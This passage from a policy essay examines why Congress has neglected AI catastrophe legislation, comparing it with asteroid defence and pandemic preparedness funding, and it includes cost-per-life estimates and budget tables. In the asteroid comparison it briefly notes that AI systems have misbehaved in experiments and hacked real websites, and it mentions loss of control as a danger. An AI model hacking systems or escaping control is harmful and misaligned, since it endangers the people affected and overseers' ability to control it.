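The Great American AI Act, which Trahan and Obernolte released as a draft in June 2026 with two more members from each party, did include such rules. Developers with more than $500 million in revenue would have had to publish how they managed catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million a day for breaking the bill's safety requirements. In return, states would have lost the power to regulate how companies develop AI models, though they could still regulate how people use them. That limit on states would have expired after three years.

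The draft still lost the support of some safety groups because it would override state laws. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI praised its attention to catastrophe and loss of control but opposed pre-emption, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* described the draft as the best chance yet for significant federal action, but reported that industry groups and trade unions also opposed it, so pre-emption hadn't secured the industry's support either.

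The sponsors then tried a smaller bargain with the July version of the FRONTIER Act, a separate bill drawn from the draft (Baeza Garcia (2026), in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). It left most state AI laws alone, and several AI safety organisations endorsed it. But in their September letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation and its allies said that Congress should not give up strong state laws for weaker federal standards.

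By 4 December, all three main frontier proposals left stronger state laws in place, which Hashim and colleagues call a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Obernolte had not formally joined the revised FRONTIER Act, but Trahan was still talking to him. Dropping pre-emption removed the safety groups' main objection, but sponsors had not yet shown that a bill without it could win 60 votes in the Senate.

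### How to find a blocked majority

Congress's rules can explain why a law hasn't passed only if a majority in Congress wants it. The best evidence that the rules are the obstacle is a majority that supports a law but never gets to vote on it, and for AI safety that evidence is mixed.

On 16 September, 107 House Democrats asked Speaker Mike Johnson to cancel the recess and hold votes on AI safeguards (Stan, *Action, not vacation*, 2026). That is about half of House Democrats and well short of the 218 members needed for a majority of the full House. Support is probably wider than the letter shows, because no Republican signed it. The same day, ten members from both parties told House leaders in a separate letter that committees had already sent dozens of bipartisan bills to the full House (Office of Representative Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*,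 2026).

But agreeing that the House should vote on something is much easier than agreeing on a bill. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, found lawmakers "all over the map", even within their parties. Trahan told reporters that the proposals were ready and "we just need the willpower".

A **discharge petition** is a better test. If 218 House members sign one, they can force a vote over the Speaker's objection. In November 2025 a petition forced a vote on a bill to release the government's files on the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. House leaders had resisted the vote for months, and then the bill passed 427 to 1. If a petition for an AI testing bill got 218 signatures, it would show that the leaders had been blocking a majority. A failed petition would be weaker evidence, because signatures are public and members of the majority party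 may not want to defy their leaders.

The explanation probably depends on the bill. Measures such as writing the federal testing institute into law passed committee with support from both parties and then stalled, which suggests that legislative procedure held them up. Nobody has shown that licensing or a ban on superintelligence has majority support.

The new Congress will test this, because Democrats take control of the House floor in January 2027 while the 60-vote rule and the president's veto remain. If Republican leaders were the main obstacle in the House, the cheap bills should pass there within months. If Democratic leaders also don't bring them to a vote, Republican leaders were not the only obstacle. The test is imperfect because the election also changed the members.

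### Three kinds of shared protection

Countries can free ride on one another's safety measures, just as households can. The economist Scott Barrett showed in *Why Cooperate?* (2007) that how tempting this is depends on how countries' efforts combine. In the table, three hypothetical countries make efforts of 10, 5 and 1.

| Kind of public good | What sets the level of protection | Protection | What a national legislature should be expected to do |
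|---|---|---|---|
| Single best effort, such as deflecting an asteroid | The largest effort | 10 | Pay for everyone if its own country gains enough, and otherwise wait for a bigger one |
| Weakest link, such as eradicating a disease | The smallest effort | 1 | Match the others, and help those that fall behind |
| Sum of efforts, such as cutting greenhouse gases | The total | 16 | Do too little, because most of the benefit goes abroad |

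AI safety has features of all three. If researchers found a reliable way to control advanced systems and published it, every country could use it, so one rich country could pay for the work. If any developer could cause a global catastrophe, protection might be only as good as the least careful country's rules. And if each powerful system adds some risk, the overall danger depends on all of them together.

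People disagree about which kind AI safety is because they disagree about where the danger will come from. Congress can do a great deal alone if only a few American companies can build the most dangerous systems, but much less if such systems soon become cheap to build.

Even then, national action is less futile than the weakest-link comparison suggests. Suppose American systems have a 3% chance of causing a catastrophe, and Chinese systems independently have a 2% chance. The combined risk is 1 − (0.97 × 0.98), or 4.94%. If an American law cut the American risk to 1%, the combined risk would fall by about two-fifths, to 2.98%, even if China did nothing.

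Free riding is also a poor explanation for neglecting cheap measures. Shulman and Thornley argue that modest spending on AI safety would be worth the cost to the United States even if it counted only American lives.

The order in which governments acted also fits the theory poorly. Small jurisdictions get the smallest share of a global benefit, so under the theory they should be the most willing to leave prevention to others. California has about 0.5% of the world's people, yet it passed a frontier safety law before Congress did.

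### The race with China

A country that free rides hopes others will do the work. Opponents of American limits on AI more often fear that a rival will take advantage of them. Their argument has four steps:

1. National limits slow American developers.
2. Chinese developers carry on at full speed.
3. China takes the lead.
4. A Chinese lead would be more dangerous than unrestricted American development.

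Both parties take the rivalry with China seriously. Eight Republicans and eight Democrats attended *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead*, a June 2025 hearing of the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In a September 2026 post reported by Solender, Trump called the danger a hoax and wrote that President Xi Jinping had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way.

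Limits on AI developers could end the American lead or only shorten it, depending on how they slow developers. Suppose American companies are eight months ahead. If testing delays every release by six weeks, the lead in released models shrinks to about six and a half months and stays there. If a rule permanently makes American progress 10% slower, the lead lasts 80 months. A rule that halved the speed of progress would end it in 16 months. Publishing a safety plan or reporting an incident should take almost no time, so the argument that limits would give up the lead hardly applies to these measures, which are the ones Congress has found easiest to neglect.

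Some safety rules would help protect the American lead in AI. The Great American AI Act would have made large developers explain how they guard their models' weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model. Van Hollen's plan combines compulsory independent evaluations with stronger export controls, so Congress could slow a foreign competitor while requiring more of American companies.

The claim that a Chinese lead would be worse also needs its own argument. It is persuasive if the main danger is an authoritarian government using AI to dominate others, but much less so if the danger is loss of control. A system nobody can control could kill Americans wherever it was built, and a close race gives developers on both sides less time for precautions.

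The argument does count heavily against a ban on superintelligence that applies only in the United States. Barrett uses the term **mutual restraint** for agreements not to do something, such as test nuclear weapons, and discusses them separately from the three kinds of public good in the table. A country that holds back alone accepts the disadvantages and may gain little safety, so a ban would be much more useful if China accepted one too and each country could check that the other was complying.

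None of this shows that fear of China is the reason legislators don't act. Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, attended the 2025 hearing and is a sponsor of the "kill switch" bill, so concern about China and support for safeguards can go together. Trump has less need of the China argument, because someone who thinks the danger is a hoax would presumably oppose limits whatever China did. Researchers could separate fear of China from disbelief in the danger by asking opponents whether they would vote for a law that took effect only once China had adopted a similar one. If many said yes, fear of falling behind would explain much of the opposition.

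## Comparing with asteroid defence

In 2005, Congress gave NASA, the US space agency, a target for finding asteroids but not the money to meet it, and NASA missed the deadline. Nobody makes money from an asteroid impact, and hardly anyone lobbies against looking for asteroids. The search costs about a dollar a year for each American, everyone would benefit from it, and astronomers can estimate the probability of an impact. Congress's failure to fund the target suggests that company opposition is not the main reason legislatures neglect catastrophes.

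### From Jupiter to a missed deadline

In July 1994 fragments of the comet Shoemaker-Levy 9 hit Jupiter and left dark marks, some as large as the Earth, that amateurs could see through small telescopes. The same year the House of Representatives asked NASA for a programme to find asteroids at least a kilometre wide, large enough to do damage worldwide. NASA began the search in 1998, aiming to find 90% of them within ten years. It spent about $4 million a year and reached the target around 2011. None of the asteroids it found is on course to hit the Earth in the next century.

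In 2005 Congress passed the George E. Brown Jr. Near-Earth Object Survey Act, which told NASA to find at least 90% of the objects 140 metres or wider by 2020. An object 140 metres wide is too small to end civilisation but could devastate a region. The Act provided no funding, and for five years the search got less than $4 million a year, which was less than NASA's headquarters staff spent on travel (Dreier 2019, *How NASA's Planetary Defense Budget Grew By More Than 4000%*). By January 2019 astronomers had found only 40% of these objects.

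Funding eventually grew. The figures below come from Dreier up to 2019 and from NASA's *FY 2026 President's Budget Request Summary* (2025) after that, and are not adjusted for inflation.

| Financial year | Planetary defence, $ million | Largest project |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 | 3.7 | Searches with telescopes on the ground |
| 2012 | 20.4 | The same |
| 2014 | 40.5 | The same |
| 2016 | 50 | The same, plus early work on DART, a test of deflection |
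| 2018 | 76 | DART (41) |
| 2019 | 157 | DART (98) |
| 2024 | 296.7 | NEO Surveyor, a space telescope (255.7) |
| 2026 (request) | 304.2 | NEO Surveyor (266.3) |
| 2028 (projection) | 81.0 | Searches and other work (44.0) |

One telescope accounts for most of the recent funding. Without it, the 2024 figure would be $41 million, about the same as ten years earlier. The projected fall in 2028 is less alarming than it looks, because NASA expected to have launched the telescope by then.

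### Whether the spending was too low

NASA missed the deadline for the target Congress set, but that target may have been too ambitious. To judge the spending, we need to compare the lives a measure would save on average with its cost, as we do for AI.

Large asteroids hit the Earth much less often than small ones. The frequencies in the next table are astronomers' rough estimates, based on counts of asteroids and craters. The death tolls are based on simple assumptions. For objects under a kilometre, the assumptions are that an impact kills everyone in the area it devastates and that people are spread evenly over the globe, oceans included. For objects of 1–10 km, the assumption is that a tenth of humanity dies.

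| Width of object | Chance of an impact each year | Deaths if it happens | Expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50–140 m | 1 in 2,000 | 50,000 | 25 |
| 140 m–1 km | 1 in 30,000 | 1 million | 33 |
| 1–10 km | 1 in 700,000 | 800 million | 1,140 |
| Over 10 km | 1 in 100 million | 8 billion | 80 |

These are the odds before anyone had searched. Nearly all the expected deaths come from objects wider than a kilometre, so NASA was right to look for those first.

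The kilometre survey cost roughly $50 million. It saves lives only if it finds an asteroid on course to hit Earth and someone deflects it. Suppose deflection works half the time. Over a century, a survey that finds 90% of the objects of 1–10 km would save 1,140 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 100, or about 51,000 lives on average, for about $1,000 each. A deflection mission adds almost nothing to the expected cost, because there is only a 1-in-7,000 chance of needing one in that century.

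US agencies are willing to pay around $10 million to save a life, so the survey was a bargain, and Congress should have wanted it sooner. Congress asked NASA to study such a survey in 1990, but the survey didn't begin until 1998. Each year of delay left 1,140 expected deaths unaddressed. Even if an earlier warning could have prevented only a tenth of those, the expected lives saved would have been worth about $1.1 billion, or $47 million counting only Americans. Avoiding a year's delay would have cost about $4 million, so this was underinvestment by almost any standard.

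The costs and benefits of NEO Surveyor are much closer. NASA officials expected it to meet the target set in 2005 15 years sooner than telescopes on the ground would. Suppose that for those 15 years astronomers have found 90% of the objects between 140 metres and a kilometre across instead of 40%, and again that half of the dangerous ones they find could be deflected. The telescope would save 33 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 15, or about 124 lives. NASA committed to a development cost of $1.2 billion, so each life saved would cost just under $10 million.

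That is about break-even, and the assumptions could easily be off by a factor of three in either direction. Counting property damage would improve the result. Counting only American lives would raise the cost to more than $200 million per life, so Congress is spending more than American lives alone would justify. The United States clearly spent too little on asteroid defence in the 1990s, but it is hard to show that it still does.

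Congress therefore doesn't always treat tiny probabilities as zero. Before anyone had searched for dangerous asteroids, the yearly chance of an impact that might cause human extinction was about 1 in 100 million. The superforecasters' estimate of extinction from all causes is about 1 in 10,000 a year. If AI accounts for a tenth of that, it is a thousand times more likely to cause human extinction than asteroids were. Yet in 2024 planetary defence got about 30 times the $10 million that Congress allowed the federal AI testing institute. The true ratio is lower because the government also pays for some AI safety work elsewhere. Even so, a low estimate of the danger from AI can't by itself justify the difference.

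### What the public wants from NASA

When the Pew Research Center (2023) asked 10,329 American adults about NASA's priorities, monitoring asteroids that might hit the Earth came first. *Pew Poll* (2023) reported that 60% considered it a top priority, compared with 12% for sending people to the Moon. A 2018 survey had similar results.

In 2024 NASA's exploration programme, which includes the return to the Moon, received $7.6 billion, about 26 times as much as planetary defence. Rockets for astronauts cost far more than telescopes, so the budget isn't a simple ranking of Congress's priorities. Still, the poll suggests that a legislator would not have lost votes by supporting the asteroid search.

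That legislator had little to gain from voters either. Pew asked people to rank NASA's tasks against each other, not against concerns such as the cost of living. The Planetary Society, which campaigns for space science and asteroid defence, acknowledged in *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026) that space science played no part in that month's elections.

### Why the money eventually came

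Dramatic events seem to have led more reliably to instructions for NASA than to funding. The comet's collision with Jupiter led to a request for a survey, but the survey didn't start for another four years and had a tiny budget. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres wide exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than 1,000 people, mostly with broken glass. NASA's search budget doubled the following year, but Dreier points out that the White House had settled on the increase before the explosion.

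His own explanation is that the asteroid search gained funding because it served other goals. The Obama administration cancelled a programme to return astronauts to the Moon and decided to send them to an asteroid instead. Its 2011 budget request raised funding for the search from $3.8 million to $20.8 million, partly to find asteroids that astronauts could visit. The 2014 request doubled the search budget, this time to help find a small asteroid that a spacecraft could tow into orbit around the Moon. NASA never carried out either mission, but the search kept its larger budget.

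DART, a spacecraft that NASA planned to crash into an asteroid, had local support. The Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory in Maryland managed the project and had no other planetary mission lined up for its engineers. Congress began paying for DART in 2017, two years before NASA formally proposed it. Dreier thinks this was probably because the laboratory needed work.

This account comes from the Planetary Society's chief of space policy, who has spent years working out which arguments win funding. It relies largely on timing and on the wording of budget requests. An expert report in early 2010 also argued for a larger search, so astronauts may not account for the whole increase. But the danger was the same in 2010 as in 2005, so it is hard to explain the increase by the danger alone.

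The people an asteroid might kill never organised. If he is right, they didn't need to, because a laboratory with jobs to protect campaigned for asteroid defence. That got round Olson's problem, in which nobody has enough at stake to campaign for a benefit everyone shares.

DART also worked. In September 2022 it hit Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that circles a larger one, and shortened its orbit by about 33 minutes. NASA had set the minimum for success at 73 seconds.

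### The telescope that kept losing

NEO Surveyor had more trouble getting funded than DART. Many asteroids are too dark for ordinary telescopes to see easily, but sunlight warms them, and an infrared telescope in space can detect the heat. Its team repeatedly entered NASA's competitions for planetary science missions and lost. The judges wanted the best science, which put a telescope designed mainly to protect people at a disadvantage. The project moved forward only after planetary defence got its own budget line.

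Dreier (2022) reports in *NEO Surveyor is confirmed* that NASA formally committed to the NEO Surveyor telescope more than 15 years after work on the idea began. By then the launch had slipped from 2026 to 2028. Congress added $50 million for 2023, but SpaceNews reported that this was too little to restore the earlier date.

The prospects for NASA's NEO Surveyor telescope have since improved. NASA's *Near-Earth Object Surveyor* (2026) gives a launch date no earlier than September 2027, and in October 2026 NASA (2026) announced that the telescope's sunshade was ready. The White House wanted to cut NASA's science budget almost in half for the 2026 financial year, but it requested more money for NEO Surveyor than the telescope had received in 2024. Congress rejected most of the cuts and gave the telescope $300 million, $33.7 million more than the White House requested (Kiraly, *You just saved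 NASA's budget*, 2026).

The telescope's 2027 funding is less certain. In May a House committee approved at least $283.7 million for it (*House Appropriators Reject Deep Cuts to NASA in FY2027*, 2026). But in mid-November Congress still hadn't agreed on a full-year budget, and the government's temporary funding was due to run out on 11 December. The Planetary Society thought the decision would probably fall to the new Congress.

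### What AI has in common with asteroids

Preventing AI catastrophe, like asteroid defence, can begin with inexpensive measures. NASA could start cataloguing asteroids for $4 million a year without deciding whether anyone would ever need to deflect one. Similarly, testing AI models and requiring companies to report incidents would cost little and wouldn't require deciding whether stronger measures will be needed.

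Preventing AI catastrophe could easily become an unfunded mandate too. Congress could write the federal testing institute into law and still give it about as little money as the asteroid search had in 2006. NASA already had telescopes and astronomers, but a new AI regulator would have to hire people whom the companies can pay far more.

AI has no good equivalent of the comet's collision with Jupiter, which hurt nobody and left no doubt that large objects still hit planets. AI systems have misbehaved in experiments and hacked real websites. This is useful evidence, but people can reasonably disagree about whether a small failure shows that a much larger one is possible. Physicists agree on why an asteroid ten times as wide does more damage, but researchers have no comparable rule for predicting the harm an AI system with ten times the computing power could do.

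Asteroid 2024 YR4 shows how much that agreement helps. Astronomers discovered it in December 2024, and on 18 February 2025 NASA put its chance of hitting the Earth in 2032 at 3.1%, a record for an object of its size. Within a week the estimate had dropped almost to zero. Such a rise and fall is a normal result of the method rather than a false alarm. If astronomers know only that an asteroid will cross somewhere on a line 1.3 million km long, and the Earth takes up 13,000 km of it, the chance of a hit is 1%. If better observations shorten the line to 420,000 km with the Earth still on it, the chance rises to 3.1%. When further observations shorten the line so that the Earth is no longer on it, the chance falls to zero.

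Legislators didn't have to choose between rival experts on the asteroid threat, because a few more nights of telescope observations settled the disagreement. Nothing similar can settle a disagreement between someone who puts the risk of extinction from AI at 5% and someone who puts it at 0.1%. Tests can show what a model does today, but much of the disagreement is about systems nobody has built.

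Laws to prevent AI catastrophe also face opponents that asteroid defence does not. A licensing law could delay a product worth billions, whereas searching for asteroids doesn't stop companies from selling their products. Much of the expertise on frontier models belongs to the companies a law would regulate, which gives them a conflict of interest that NASA did not have. NASA's contractors made money by reducing the danger.

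Free riding is another difference, since one rich country can deflect an asteroid for everyone but can't limit what developers build elsewhere.

Even the cheap first step, detecting the danger, achieves less with AI. Astronomers can usually predict a large asteroid's path for a century, so once they have found it and ruled out a collision, they need only check on it occasionally. Testers learn little from one AI model about the next, which may arrive within months and have new abilities. A testing institute would therefore need steady funding for as long as companies kept building more capable systems. Its budget couldn't shrink after one big project, as the planetary defence budget is due to do in 2028.

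## Comparing with pandemic preparedness

Congress gradually spent more on asteroid defence although no asteroid had killed an American. Covid-19 has killed more than a million Americans, and several smaller outbreaks came before it, but Congress has usually voted large sums for pandemic preparedness during an outbreak and let regular funding stagnate or shrink afterwards. This suggests that disasters don't reliably make legislatures invest in prevention.

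Public health specialists call this pattern **panic and neglect**, a phrase that Think Global Health's *Avoiding Health Spending Panic and Neglect* quotes from a 2017 World Bank report. It is the prevention cycle applied to disease, and we can watch it repeat because outbreaks come every few years.

### Emergency money and regular budgets

An agency's base budget pays for its staff and programmes every year. A **supplemental appropriation** is one-off money, usually for an emergency. The table lists the main alarms since 2001. From 2009 onwards, it counts only money that went to or through the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency. Those figures come from the Congressional Research Service's *Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) Funding Overview* (2026). The information on laws comes mostly from the Congressional Research Service's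 *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2025) and from *Never Forget. Always Prepare* (2026) by the Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response (ASPR), the health department's agency for emergencies.

| Alarm | Money from Congress | Law that followed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthrax letters, 2001 | $940 million for core preparedness in the 2002 financial year | Bioterrorism Act of 2002 and Project BioShield Act of 2004 |
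| Avian flu, 2005 | About $6.1 billion in two emergency bills | Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act of 2006 |
| H1N1 flu, 2009 | $2.0 billion | Renewal of the 2006 Act in 2013, with new provisions for children |
| Ebola, 2014 | $1.8 billion | Renewal in 2019, covering more disease programmes |
| Zika, 2016 | $394 million | The same renewal |
| Covid, 2020 | More than $65 billion | PREVENT Pandemics Act of 2022 |

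The laws lasted better than the funding. Core preparedness funding fell from $940 million in 2002 to $667 million in 2017, a 29% cut before adjusting for inflation, according to figures from the non-profit Trust for America's Health quoted in Government Technology. Greenberg (2020) found that federal support for state and local preparedness had halved since 2003. KFF Health News' *Underfunded And Under Threat* reported that a preparedness grant in Columbus, Ohio, paid for more than 20 staff in 2006 but only about 10 when Covid arrived.

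The CDC's base budget for public health mostly stayed between $6.5 billion and $8 billion from 2011 to 2021. The Covid money therefore equaled at least eight years of normal funding. In the 2019 financial year, Congress created a reserve that the CDC could draw on without waiting for an emergency bill, but it has put in only $275 million through regular budgets in eight years. It added $600 million through two Covid bills.

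Spending more during an emergency can be reasonable, as when a city pays for extra firefighters' overtime during a large fire. The worry is that the city will lay off too many firefighters once the fire is out.

### What Congress did after Covid

In September 2021, almost 18 months after Covid became a national emergency, the White House proposed spending $65.3 billion over seven to ten years to prepare for the next pandemic. Buntz (2021) reported that the White House wanted $15 billion of that to begin with.

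The plan would have cost between $6.5 billion and $9.3 billion a year. If a pandemic as bad as Covid comes once a century and kills 1.2 million Americans, the loss at $10 million per life is $12 trillion, or an average of $120 billion a year, without counting the economic damage. The plan would then pay for itself if it prevented 5–8% of the deaths. Most of the people Covid killed were old, so some economists would value each death at perhaps a third as much, and the plan would have to prevent 16–23%. Getting vaccines out a few months sooner might do that, though nobody has shown that this plan would have done so.

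Congress came closest to funding pandemic preparedness in the autumn of 2021, with the Build Back Better Act, a huge spending bill that the Senate never passed. The first version included $51.8 billion for public health and pandemic preparedness, according to KFF's *Public Health Infrastructure and Pandemic Preparedness Provisions* (2021). Democrats then halved the bill's cost, and the preparedness money shrank too. In The Hill's *Critics say Congress falling short on pandemic preparedness*, Anita Cicero of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security worried that the White House's preparedness plan would be "a smart unfunded mandate" without funding.

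In March 2022 the White House asked for even more, $88.2 billion over five years (White House, *The Biden Administration's Historic Investment in Pandemic Preparedness and Biodefense*, 2022). That month Congress left Covid money out of its main spending bill, which left almost no federal money for tests and vaccines, according to PBS's *Biden budget calls for future investments in health care*. By the 2024 budget the request had fallen to $20 billion, according to Healio's *Is the US prepared for the next pandemic?* (2024). Congress approved neither request.

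We can estimate how little preparedness funding grew by adding up four budgets: those for developing vaccines and drugs, buying the finished products, preparing for flu, and maintaining the national stockpile. They totaled $3.04 billion in 2023, according to the Alliance for Biosecurity's *FY2025 Appropriations Request* (2024), and $3.21 billion in 2026, according to ASPR's *FY 2027 President’s Budget Request*. This increase of about $170 million in annual funding didn't keep up with inflation and was less than 3% of what the 2021 plan would have cost per year.

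The CDC did better at first. Its base budget grew by 9.0% in 2022 and 11.2% in 2023, or 21% in all, and has been flat since. But prices rose by roughly as much between 2021 and 2026, so the agency can now buy about what it could before the worst pandemic in a century.

In March 2024 Congress also cancelled $4.3 billion of Covid funding, in a package that gave vaccine development another $65 million and the stockpile another $15 million (Axios, 2024). Republicans called the cancelled money unnecessary. Reclaiming funds that are no longer needed is reasonable, but the possible cuts included the genetic sequencing of viruses, which would be useful in any pandemic.

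### A preparedness law that lapsed

Many provisions of the Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act expired in September 2023, and as of early December 2026 Congress had not renewed them. The damage was limited because Congress can keep funding a programme after its authorisation expires, and it mostly did. It also extended seven provisions for short periods, most recently until 31 December 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Expiring Health Provisions* (2026). One of them lets the government quickly appoint extra medical staff in an emergency.

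Still, Congress had renewed the Act after H1N1, Ebola and Zika, which together killed far fewer Americans than Covid, so the larger disaster didn't make renewal easier. In 2023 a House committee approved two renewal bills, mostly with Republican votes, and the committee's Democrats introduced their own. The Congressional Research Service's *Pandemic and All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2024) describes a dispute over what the law should cover, especially whether to include drug shortages.

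Negotiators put a compromise into a year-end spending bill in December 2024. Congress removed it, along with many unrelated provisions, after members of Donald Trump's transition team objected to the size of the whole package (Murphy 2026, *The Future of PAHPA and National Public Health Preparedness*).

On 24 November 2026, Lori Trahan, who also sponsors the FRONTIER Act on AI, and the Republican Neal Dunn introduced a new version (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan Dunn Introduce The Protecting Americans from All-Hazards Preparedness Act* (2026)). This Congress ends on 3 January, so they will almost certainly have to reintroduce it.

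### Cuts, partial rescue and another Ebola outbreak

By 13 May 2026 the second Trump administration had terminated 444 CDC grants with $5.78 billion still unspent. Not all of them were for preparedness. In August 2025 the administration began winding down 22 federal projects on mRNA vaccines, the technology behind the most widely used Covid vaccines in the United States.

Congress protected much of the regular budget. For 2026 it cut the CDC's public health funding by only 0.2%. It also wrote detailed spending tables, which had usually been accompanying guidance, into the law itself, making it harder for officials to move money between programmes. For 2027 the administration has asked for another large cut, about 18% after adjusting for programmes it wants to move to other agencies. It also wants to end $240 million a year in grants that help hospitals prepare for emergencies.

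Federal health agencies estimated in July 2026 that they needed about $53 billion over three years but would get $20 billion if funding stayed flat, according to CIDRAP's *Federal health agencies say they need a big funding bump*. The gap should be about $2 billion smaller, because ASPR's *PHEMCE Multiyear Budget* (2026) uses the president's request for 2026, and Congress gave vaccine development, related purchases and the stockpile about $675 million more than that. Agencies also have an obvious reason to set their needs high, so $53 billion isn't a good benchmark for what Congress should spend.

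Meanwhile, a major Ebola outbreak had begun in the Democratic Republic of Congo (KFF's *Is The U.S. Stepping Up In The Fight Against Ebola?* (2026)). In June the White House prepared to ask Congress for more than $1.4 billion, including money for a Kenyan quarantine centre for exposed Americans (Hunnicutt's *Exclusive-Trump to seek more than $1.4 billion in Ebola funding from Congress* (2026)). The CDC's reserve held $541 million in March, and regular budgets were adding $25 million a year. Six years after Covid, the government was again requesting most of its outbreak money once the outbreak had started.

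International preparedness has moved slowly too. On 20 May 2025 the members of the World Health Organization (WHO) adopted a Pandemic Agreement, which WHO describes as legally binding. The United States took no part, because in January 2025 President Trump had ordered it to leave WHO and stop negotiating. The agreement isn't yet in force anywhere. Countries still have to finish an annex on sharing samples of dangerous germs and the vaccines that companies make from them, which they now aim to do by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex*. One of the agreement's negotiators warned in September 2026 that delay could put the process at risk (Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026)). The delay matters to every country, because spotting an outbreak early depends partly on the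 countries least able to detect one.

### Why Covid didn't fix attention

Fatigue fits the timing after Covid. By 2022 many people wanted to stop thinking about the disease, and Congress was refusing to fund even the response to the ongoing pandemic. But fatigue can't be the main reason preparedness funding fell after 2003, when no recent epidemic had exhausted the public.

Party conflict can't explain that earlier decline either, since the decline continued under three presidents. Party conflict probably did more harm after 2020, because Americans had fought over lockdowns, masks and vaccine requirements, and public health agencies became associated with one side. The split in the House committee fits this account, though its members were arguing about drug shortages rather than masks. The 2026 Ebola outbreak also quickly became a partisan issue. *Trump Created the Perfect Storm to Allow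 for Rapid Spread of Ebola* (2026), a press release from House Appropriations Committee Democrats, blamed the administration's actions and the silence of Republicans in Congress. The release is weak evidence of why the virus spread, but it does suggest that the parties will also argue over blame early in the next disaster.

The easiest explanation for the long decline is that preparedness has few visible beneficiaries. The journalist Eric Levitz, quoted in Common Dreams (2021), pointed out that the Americans who would die of Covid had no idea in 2019 that their lives might depend on the CDC's budget. They couldn't have organised to defend it. Nobody in Columbus could have known which residents would need the ten or so staff the city had lost, and Healy and Malhotra's results suggest that voters wouldn't have rewarded a politician for keeping those staff.

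Companies that make vaccines and drugs against rare threats do have a reason to organise, because the government is often their only large customer. For 2027 the Alliance for Biosecurity, which represents such companies, requested $1.4 billion for vaccine and drug development and nearly $1.6 billion for the stockpile. Emergent BioSolutions, which makes an anthrax vaccine, complained of "a cycle of panic and neglect" in its *PAHPA Position Paper* (2023). The company would profit from steadier funding, but that doesn't make the complaint wrong.

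If this lobbying works, budgets that buy the companies' products should do better than budgets that pay for health department staff. Between 2025 and 2026 they did:

| Budget | 2025, $ million | 2026, $ million | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccine and drug development | 1,015 | 1,050 | +3.4% |
| Purchases under Project BioShield | 825 | 850 | +3.0% |
| National stockpile | 980 | 1,000 | +2.0% |
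| CDC preparedness, largely grants to health departments | 938 | 913 | −2.7% |

The differences are small and cover only one year, so this is only weak evidence. The companies also got much less than they wanted, and they couldn't stop the administration from abandoning the mRNA projects.

### Two successes

The best-known success is Operation Warp Speed, which the first Trump administration launched in May 2020. Vaccine makers normally wait for trial results before expanding production, because a failed trial would leave them with useless doses. The government paid several companies to start manufacturing during the trials, so taxpayers carried most of that risk. Regulators authorised the first vaccine in December 2020, 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome.

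Congress had strong reasons to fund Operation Warp Speed, because people were dying, voters could see what they would get, and the companies would be paid. Warp Speed is therefore a success for emergency spending, but it doesn't show that Congress will pay for preparation in normal times.

The Biomedical Advanced Research and Development Authority (BARDA) is better evidence of that. Congress created it in the 2006 Act to help companies through the late stages of developing vaccines and drugs for emergencies. It handled many of the Warp Speed contracts, and the government would have had more trouble moving so fast without an office already experienced in this work. BARDA has lasted 20 years, and its regular budget passed $1 billion after Covid.

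It has kept its support partly because firms depend on it. At a panel that Murphy describes, Phyllis Arthur of the Biotechnology Innovation Organization, an industry group, argued that sustained federal funding reduces the risk to companies developing such products. She also compared preparedness to defence spending, which members of both parties are used to supporting.

BARDA is especially relevant to AI because Congress created it largely in response to a warning, which shows that legislators sometimes act before mass deaths. By late 2005 avian flu had killed fewer than 100 people worldwide and nobody in the United States. President George W. Bush nevertheless asked for $7.1 billion to prepare for a flu pandemic, and Congress approved most of it within eight months.

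But conditions in 2005 were unusually good. The president led the effort, Hurricane Katrina had just embarrassed an unprepared government, and the industry stood to gain. The AI warnings of September 2026 had no such support from the president, and some of the country's richest companies stood to lose from strict rules.

### What an AI "warning shot" might achieve

Most people who put their hopes in a warning shot imagine an AI disaster much smaller than Covid. If more than a million deaths didn't produce lasting investment in preparedness, a power cut or cyberattack that killed a few hundred people can't be relied on to do so for AI. An AI disaster might be easier to legislate about than a pandemic because there could be a company to blame. But people could spend months disputing whether the model, its developer or a careless user was at fault.

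Legislatures would probably have little time to act. Congress was still approving enormous sums for Covid in March 2021, but a year later it was refusing to approve more. The SAFE AI Act's 18-month delay means that companies wanting to weaken or postpone its main duties could wait until the public had lost interest.

Rules might survive this better than budgets. A law that requires AI companies to report dangerous incidents stays in force until Congress repeals it, unless it was written with an expiry date, as parts of the preparedness Act were. But a testing institute needs Congress to fund it every year, and the reporting rule would be of limited use without such an institute.

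As with the asteroid search, putting a program into law does not guarantee that it will be funded. Besides the CDC's reserve, the United States has an older Public Health Emergency Fund, meant to pay for the response to crises like Covid. Congress has put no money into it for many years. According to the Congressional Research Service, its balance in May 2026 was $56,508.

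## Comparing with climate policy

Climate change is ongoing and gradual. Scientists have measured its causes and effects for decades, so a legislature that neglects it can't blame a lack of evidence. Unlike asteroid defence and pandemic preparedness, climate policy also has powerful opponents, because some of the country's largest companies lose money when Congress cuts emissions. Between 2009 and 2025, Congress failed to pass a bill to cap emissions, passed one to subsidise cleaner energy, and then repealed much of that law.

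### The bill that passed only the House

In June 2009 the House passed the Waxman-Markey bill by 219 votes to 212. It would have cut US emissions to 17% below their 2005 level by 2020. Meng's *Political lobbying and climate policy* puts the cut by 2050 at 83% of the 2005 level.

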